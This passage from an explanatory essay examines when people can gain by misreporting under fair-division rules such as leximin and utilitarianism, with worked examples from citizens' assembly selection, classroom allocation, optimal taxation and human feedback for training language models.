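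Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that doesn't depend on any of these formulas, in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because an economy run by digital minds could be vastly richer than today's. The compromise gives up little total benefit only because humans would need so little of that wealth. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to how societies protect elderly and disabled people whose needs are expensive. Once digital minds existed, though, a strict utilitarian would want to take back even the 0.01%. So they consider designing most digital minds to support the arrangement, and ask whether it would be wrong to engineer their consent.

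## Can people gain by misreporting?

All of these divisions require knowing how much well-being each person gets from resources. In practice, whoever divides the resources usually has to ask, and people may not tell the truth if they know their answer affects their share. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

Sen's example shows the incentive to misreport. With 100 units to divide and square-root returns, leximin gives 80 to the disabled man, whose conversion rate is 1, and 20 to the pleasure-wizard, whose rate is 2. If the wizard claims that his rate is also 1, each man gets 50. The wizard's well-being rises from 8.9 to 14.1, and the disabled man's falls from 8.9 to 7.1. Under utilitarianism, the disabled man can gain by claiming a rate of 2, which raises his share from 20 to 50.

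| Rule | Honest shares (disabled man, wizard) | Who gains by claiming the other's rate | Change in that person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 20, 80 | Disabled man | 20 to 50 |
| γ = 0.5 | 38.6, 61.4 | Disabled man | 38.6 to 50 |
| γ = 1 | 50, 50 | Nobody | None |
| γ = 2 | 61.4, 38.6 | Wizard | 38.6 to 50 |
| Leximin | 80, 20 | Wizard | 20 to 50 |

Priority for the worse off therefore changes which lie benefits people. When γ is below 1, they gain by overstating their conversion rate, and when it is above 1, they gain by understating it. The gain grows with the size of the lie. If the wizard claims a rate of 0.5 under leximin, he gets 80 and the disabled man gets 20, which is the utilitarian division. If both men lie as much as they can get away with and face the same limit, they report the same rate and get 50 each, whatever γ is.

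No single value of γ protects against lies about both conversion rates and well-being that doesn't come from resources. At γ = 1 the shares don't depend on the reported rates, so people gain nothing by lying about them. But they can gain by hiding well-being that comes from other sources. Suppose two people have the same conversion rate and 5 units of such well-being each, and one of them hides those units. That person's share rises from 50 to 65 at γ = 1 and to 83 under leximin. A utilitarian would still give them 50 each.

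### Volunteers for citizens' assemblies

The best real example comes from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people, then pick a panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more than others, so organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population. With these quotas, organisers usually can't give every volunteer the same chance of being picked.

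Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) applied leximin to this problem in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*. Their algorithm finds a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. It compares volunteers' chances of selection, not their well-being, so the worst-off volunteer is the one least likely to get a seat.

In the largest of ten real pools, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. An older method gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less, while leximin gave everyone at least 2.6%. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels.

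Organisers have to rely on what volunteers say about themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give an example based on a real selection. A panel on climate policy has ten seats, with two reserved for people who are less concerned about climate change. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. If everyone tells the truth, each of the other 96 has about an 8% chance of a seat. If one of them claims to be less concerned, she becomes one of five people competing for the two reserved seats, and her chance rises to 40%. The chances of the four who really are less concerned fall from 50% to 40%.

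Any algorithm that fills the quotas and treats members of a group alike creates this incentive. Leximin can make it much worse. Suppose a panel of 20 must include exactly ten people from the city and exactly ten graduates. There are 1,000 volunteers:

- 100 graduates from the city
- 100 people from the countryside without degrees
- 800 people from the city without degrees

A panel could include one of the 800 only if it also included a graduate from the countryside to balance the numbers, and none has volunteered. So the 800 have no chance, and the other 200 have a 10% chance each.

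Suppose one of the 800 falsely claims to be a graduate from the countryside. Every panel that includes him has room for exactly one of the other 799. Those 799 have the lowest chances, and only selecting him more often can raise them, so leximin puts him on every panel. His chance rises from zero to 100%, and each of the 799 gets a chance of about 0.13%.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues use a case like this to prove that a single liar can secure selection however large the pool is. If a group of liars is smaller than half the panel, each member can also take a seat from other groups with certainty. The same is true of an algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's chances (γ = 1). Setting γ to 1 offers no protection here because the lie changes which panels the quotas allow.

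The paper then tested three kinds of lie on data from eight real selections, copying each pool several times to see whether having more volunteers would make lying less effective. In the simplest, a volunteer claims the most underrepresented answer to every question, such as the level of education that fewest volunteers have relative to the population. The volunteer needs only a rough idea of who tends not to volunteer. Under leximin, this strategy remained highly effective even in large pools, as did the second, which was to tell the most advantageous lie about a single feature. The third was to copy the answers of whichever real volunteers had the highest chance of selection. It became less useful as the pool grew, because the liar had to share those volunteers' seats with more people.

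These lies were simulated, so they show what a volunteer could gain, not how often volunteers lie. The evidence on how often they lie is weaker. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) report anecdotes from organisers that people do misreport, usually alone and usually by claiming to belong to a more marginalised group, especially when the claim is hard to check.

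### What safer selection methods give up

Leximin is easy to manipulate because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. One alternative, minimax, makes the highest chance as low as possible. This greatly reduces what a liar can gain, but it can leave people out. In each of the eight selections that Flanigan, Liang and colleagues studied, a method that is essentially minimax gave at least one volunteer no chance of being selected.

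Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes the sum of two ratios, the highest chance of selection divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. In seven of nine real selections, its lowest chance was within 10% of leximin's and its highest was within 10% of the best achievable. In the other two, its lowest chance was 70% and 72% of leximin's, but its highest was 1.4 and 1.1 times the best achievable, compared with 3.5 and 2 times for leximin. In four of the nine, the quotas guaranteed one volunteer's selection under every method, so those cases provide little evidence about how well the methods limit high chances.

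A newer method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability of being chosen. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) call this maximum entropy, after a measure of randomness. It is equivalent to drawing 20 names from a hat repeatedly until they fit the quotas, though actually doing that would take far too long. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that as the pool grows, the amount a person can gain by lying shrinks about as fast as possible, under assumptions equivalent to those Flanigan, Liang and colleagues used.

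The table applies the four methods to the example with 800 people from the city without degrees. The larger pool has the same proportions.

| Method | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Liar's chance, 100,000 volunteers | Lowest chance, 1,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 100% | 0.13% |
| Maximum entropy | 91% | 7% | 0.11% |
| Goldilocks | 57% | 6% | 0.07% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

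The proof for maximum entropy concerns how the gain falls in large pools, but with 1,000 volunteers the liar still has a 91% chance. Goldilocks also has a guarantee, but it applies only if everyone could be on some panel when all volunteers are honest, which isn't true of the 800.

Maximum entropy gives up more fairness in real selections than this example suggests. Across 47 real selections, the lowest chance of being selected averaged 3.4% under maximum entropy, compared with 8.0% under leximin and 7.7% under Goldilocks. The medians were 0.8%, 5.2% and 5.0%. de Azevedo and Gölz also offer a version that aims for leximin's selection chances and is otherwise as random as possible. That version would presumably bring back leximin's incentives to misreport, since a volunteer cares mainly about being selected.

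On this evidence, Goldilocks is the better choice for an organiser who wants to protect the least likely volunteers, because it protects them almost as well as leximin does. Recruiting more volunteers would also help under any of these methods except leximin.

### When leximin is strategyproof

In some settings, nobody can gain by misreporting under leximin. *Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) presents a way for a Californian school district to share unused classrooms among charter schools (publicly funded but independently run). Each school reports how many classrooms it needs and which buildings it would accept. A school is counted as satisfied if it gets all the classrooms it needs in one acceptable building, and anything less counts as nothing. The method then uses leximin to choose a lottery based on the schools' chances of being satisfied.

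Suppose a building has four free classrooms, and one school needs three while another needs two. A rule that fills as many classrooms as possible gives the building to the school that needs three. The school that needs two can get the building instead by claiming to need four. Leximin gives each school a 50% chance, and that false claim doesn't change either school's chance.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a school could raise its chance from 50% to 75% by lying. Leximin had already made the lowest chances as high as possible, so the chance of some other school, at 50% or less, must have fallen. Leximin allows such a loss only when it helps a school that appears even worse off. But the lying school can't appear worse off than it is, because leximin never gives a school classrooms that don't meet its stated needs. Whenever the school gets classrooms it can really use, it therefore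 also counts as satisfied under its report. Its apparent chance is then at least 75%, so leximin would have helped the other school first.

The pleasure-wizard breaks this condition. When he claims a conversion rate of 1 and gets 50 units, he appears to have a well-being of 7.1 but really has 14.1. His lie gets him more resources and also hides how much they benefit him. Kurokawa and colleagues call the condition "optimal utilization" and say it is perhaps the most stringent of the four that their general proof requires.

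The proof also covers some preferences that aren't all or nothing, such as those of people who share a computer system and need processors and memory in fixed proportions. In this case, though, leximin measures each person's benefit as a fraction of the most that person could get. On that scale, the wizard and the disabled man would be equal with 50 units each, so leximin would no longer compensate the disabled man for his low conversion rate.

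Similar results hold for dividing objects that each person either wants or doesn't want. *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* (2020) describes a rule for this case that no group can manipulate to the benefit of all its members. The rule maximises the product of people's well-being levels, as does every leximin division in this setting.

Under leximin, volunteers for an assembly can gain by lying about who they are, because the quotas give some kinds of people a better chance of a seat. This is true even though volunteers, like schools seeking classrooms, either get what they want or don't. The classroom proof covers only lies about what a school needs and would accept, and even with those lies a school can sometimes help an ally. In one example with nine schools, a school that overstates its needs keeps its own 25% chance of getting classrooms and raises another school's chance from 50%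 to 62.5%.

### Hidden ability and taxation

Economists have studied hidden ability most in the theory of taxation, beginning with work James Mirrlees published in 1971. A government can see what people earn but not what they could earn. Someone who could earn a lot can therefore work less and pass for someone who couldn't.

Suppose one worker produces 1 unit an hour and another produces 2. Each worker's well-being is their income minus half the square of the hours they work. Without taxes, they work for 1 hour and 2 hours, earn 1 and 4, and have well-being of 0.5 and 2. A government that could see their abilities and followed leximin would transfer 0.75 from the more able worker to the other, leaving both at 1.25. But the more able worker could instead work for half an hour, earn 1 and collect the 0.75. His well-being would then be about 1.63, and nobody would be paying for the transfer.

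The government has to make honest work at least as attractive to the abler worker as pretending to be less able. The highest well-being it can then give the less able worker is 1.14, with the abler worker at 1.27. To achieve this, it has to reduce the less able worker's hours from 1 to 0.57, because a position with low earnings and a smaller income is less tempting to imitate. Hidden ability therefore leaves the worst-off person with less well-being, even when the government cares only about helping that person.

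In Sen's example, utilitarianism gives people a reason to overstate their ability, but in taxation it can give them a reason to understate it. If each further unit of income adds less to well-being, a utilitarian government that could see ability would give both workers the same income and have the abler one work twice as long. He would gain by hiding his ability. Sen's wizard benefits from seeming able because his ability makes resources more useful to him, whereas the abler worker's ability makes him more useful to other people.

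The limit can be tighter for someone who can't work at all. Suppose a woman has no earnings and a disability that lowers her well-being by 0.5 whatever her income. The abler worker still earns 4, and working lowers his well-being by 2. If the government could verify her disability, it would transfer 1.25 from him to her, and both would be at 0.75. If it can't, he could stop working, pretend to have the disability, and claim the 1.25 himself. To keep him from gaining by this, the government can give her at most 1, which leaves her at 0.5 and him at 1.

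A reliable medical assessment would remove the problem. George Akerlof argued more generally in 1978 that a government can be more generous to needy people if it can identify them by something other than low income. But assessments are sometimes wrong, and a disabled person rejected by mistake gets none of the extra support.

### Strategic feedback in language models

People who rate a language model's answers may also have reasons to misreport, since their ratings affect how the model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for the group with the lowest expected reward, is not strategyproof, and neither is a method that maximises average reward.

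One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to both raters. The second is worth 0.75 to one of them, Ann, and nothing to the other, Ben. If both are honest, maximising the average and maximising the minimum (maximin) both lead to the first answer every time. Suppose Ann exaggerates, so that the first answer appears to be worth nothing to her. A model trained on the average then always gives the second answer, which leaves Ann at 0.75 and Ben at 0. A model trained by maximin gives the second answer 40% of the time, which leaves Ann at 0.6 and Ben at 0.3. Ann gains by lying under both objectives, but in this case maximin limits the harm to Ben.

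Making a method fully strategyproof can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the possible average welfare in the worst case. This is because a classic voting theorem implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or consider only two fixed options.

The proposed method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then uses the median instead of the average. If three raters value a feature at 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5. If the third rater claims 100 instead, the median stays at 5, but the average rises from about 5 to about 36. Under further assumptions, what a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each person rates more answers, and the loss in average welfare shrinks as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

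The median has a drawback for anyone who wants to give priority to the worst off. It resists exaggeration by giving little influence to extreme reports, including honest ones from people with unusual needs. If one rater in ten badly needs some feature and the others don't care about it, the median is zero.

A second approach starts from how a model affects people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model by how much more of each feature it delivers than choosing between answers at random would. If answers differed only in detail and warmth, for example, two numbers would describe the model. Each person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, weighted by what that person values. Training a model to maximise total welfare is then a standard problem, finding the best point in a convex set.

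This makes it easier to find strategyproof rules. One rule settles each question by a vote that counts which answer people prefer but not how strongly. Another picks a person at random for each question and gives the answer that person would choose. Nobody can gain by exaggerating under either rule. But if nine people gain 1 from an answer and a tenth loses 100, picking people at random still produces that answer 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from this rule has no limit.

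They also show how to put a floor under everyone's welfare. Setting the floor as high as possible gives maximin. Because the floor depends on what people say they value, someone could presumably gain by exaggerating how badly a model serves them.

The paper compared these options using recorded preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language models' answers. Picking people at random lost only a limited part of the possible welfare in all four cases. Some of the 2,387 people in the language model data did worse under this rule than they would have with random answers. The same happened under standard RLHF and when maximising total welfare. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare.

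Standard RLHF is strategyproof in one limiting case, where raters always choose the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, and the training questions match the ones people later ask. In that case, a rater has no way to express a stronger preference than anyone else. Real raters are less consistent, so someone with a mild preference can make it look strong by choosing the same way every time.

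Training for the worst-off group (maximin) may give people another incentive to organise. It can give 1% of users as much say as the other 99%. A small bloc that pretended to disagree with everyone else could therefore gain much influence, especially if the algorithm inferred groups from people's choices. This is an inference from how the objective works, and nobody seems to have observed it.

There is little evidence about whether real raters misreport when they have something to gain. The results of Kleine Buening and colleagues are mathematical, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the recorded choices as sincere. Paid raters may not care enough about a model's later behaviour to lie about their preferences, while companies and political groups might care a lot.

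### Are more capable people better at misreporting?

The formulas give some reason to worry about misreporting. If only the wizard can lie convincingly, he gains by claiming a lower conversion rate under leximin or a higher one under utilitarianism, and the disabled man loses either way. Under utilitarianism the disabled man could also gain by lying, but he may be less able to lie convincingly, particularly if his disability is cognitive. None of the studies of assemblies or language models measured whether more capable people lie more successfully, so that is an inference.

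The simulations of citizens' assemblies suggest that people may not need much skill to gain by misreporting. Claiming the most underrepresented answer to every question required neither access to the algorithm nor any calculation. But a person still has to realise that lying would help. People with less education are often underrepresented, and if graduates claim to have no degree, they take seats that the quotas reserve for people with less education.

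A test can expose people who claim more ability than they have, which is the lie that would benefit them under utilitarianism in Sen's example. Under leximin, people gain by claiming less ability, which is harder to catch because anyone can fail a test on purpose. Psychologists have ways to detect deliberate failure, but these can also wrongly cast suspicion on people with real impairments.

There is better evidence that less educated people are at a disadvantage in proving a genuine need. In a 2019 paper, Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied the closure of US Social Security offices, which help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding area fell by 16%. The effect was largest for applicants with little education and for those with moderately severe conditions. Stricter checks meant to stop able people from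 misreporting could therefore also keep benefits from disabled people who tell the truth.
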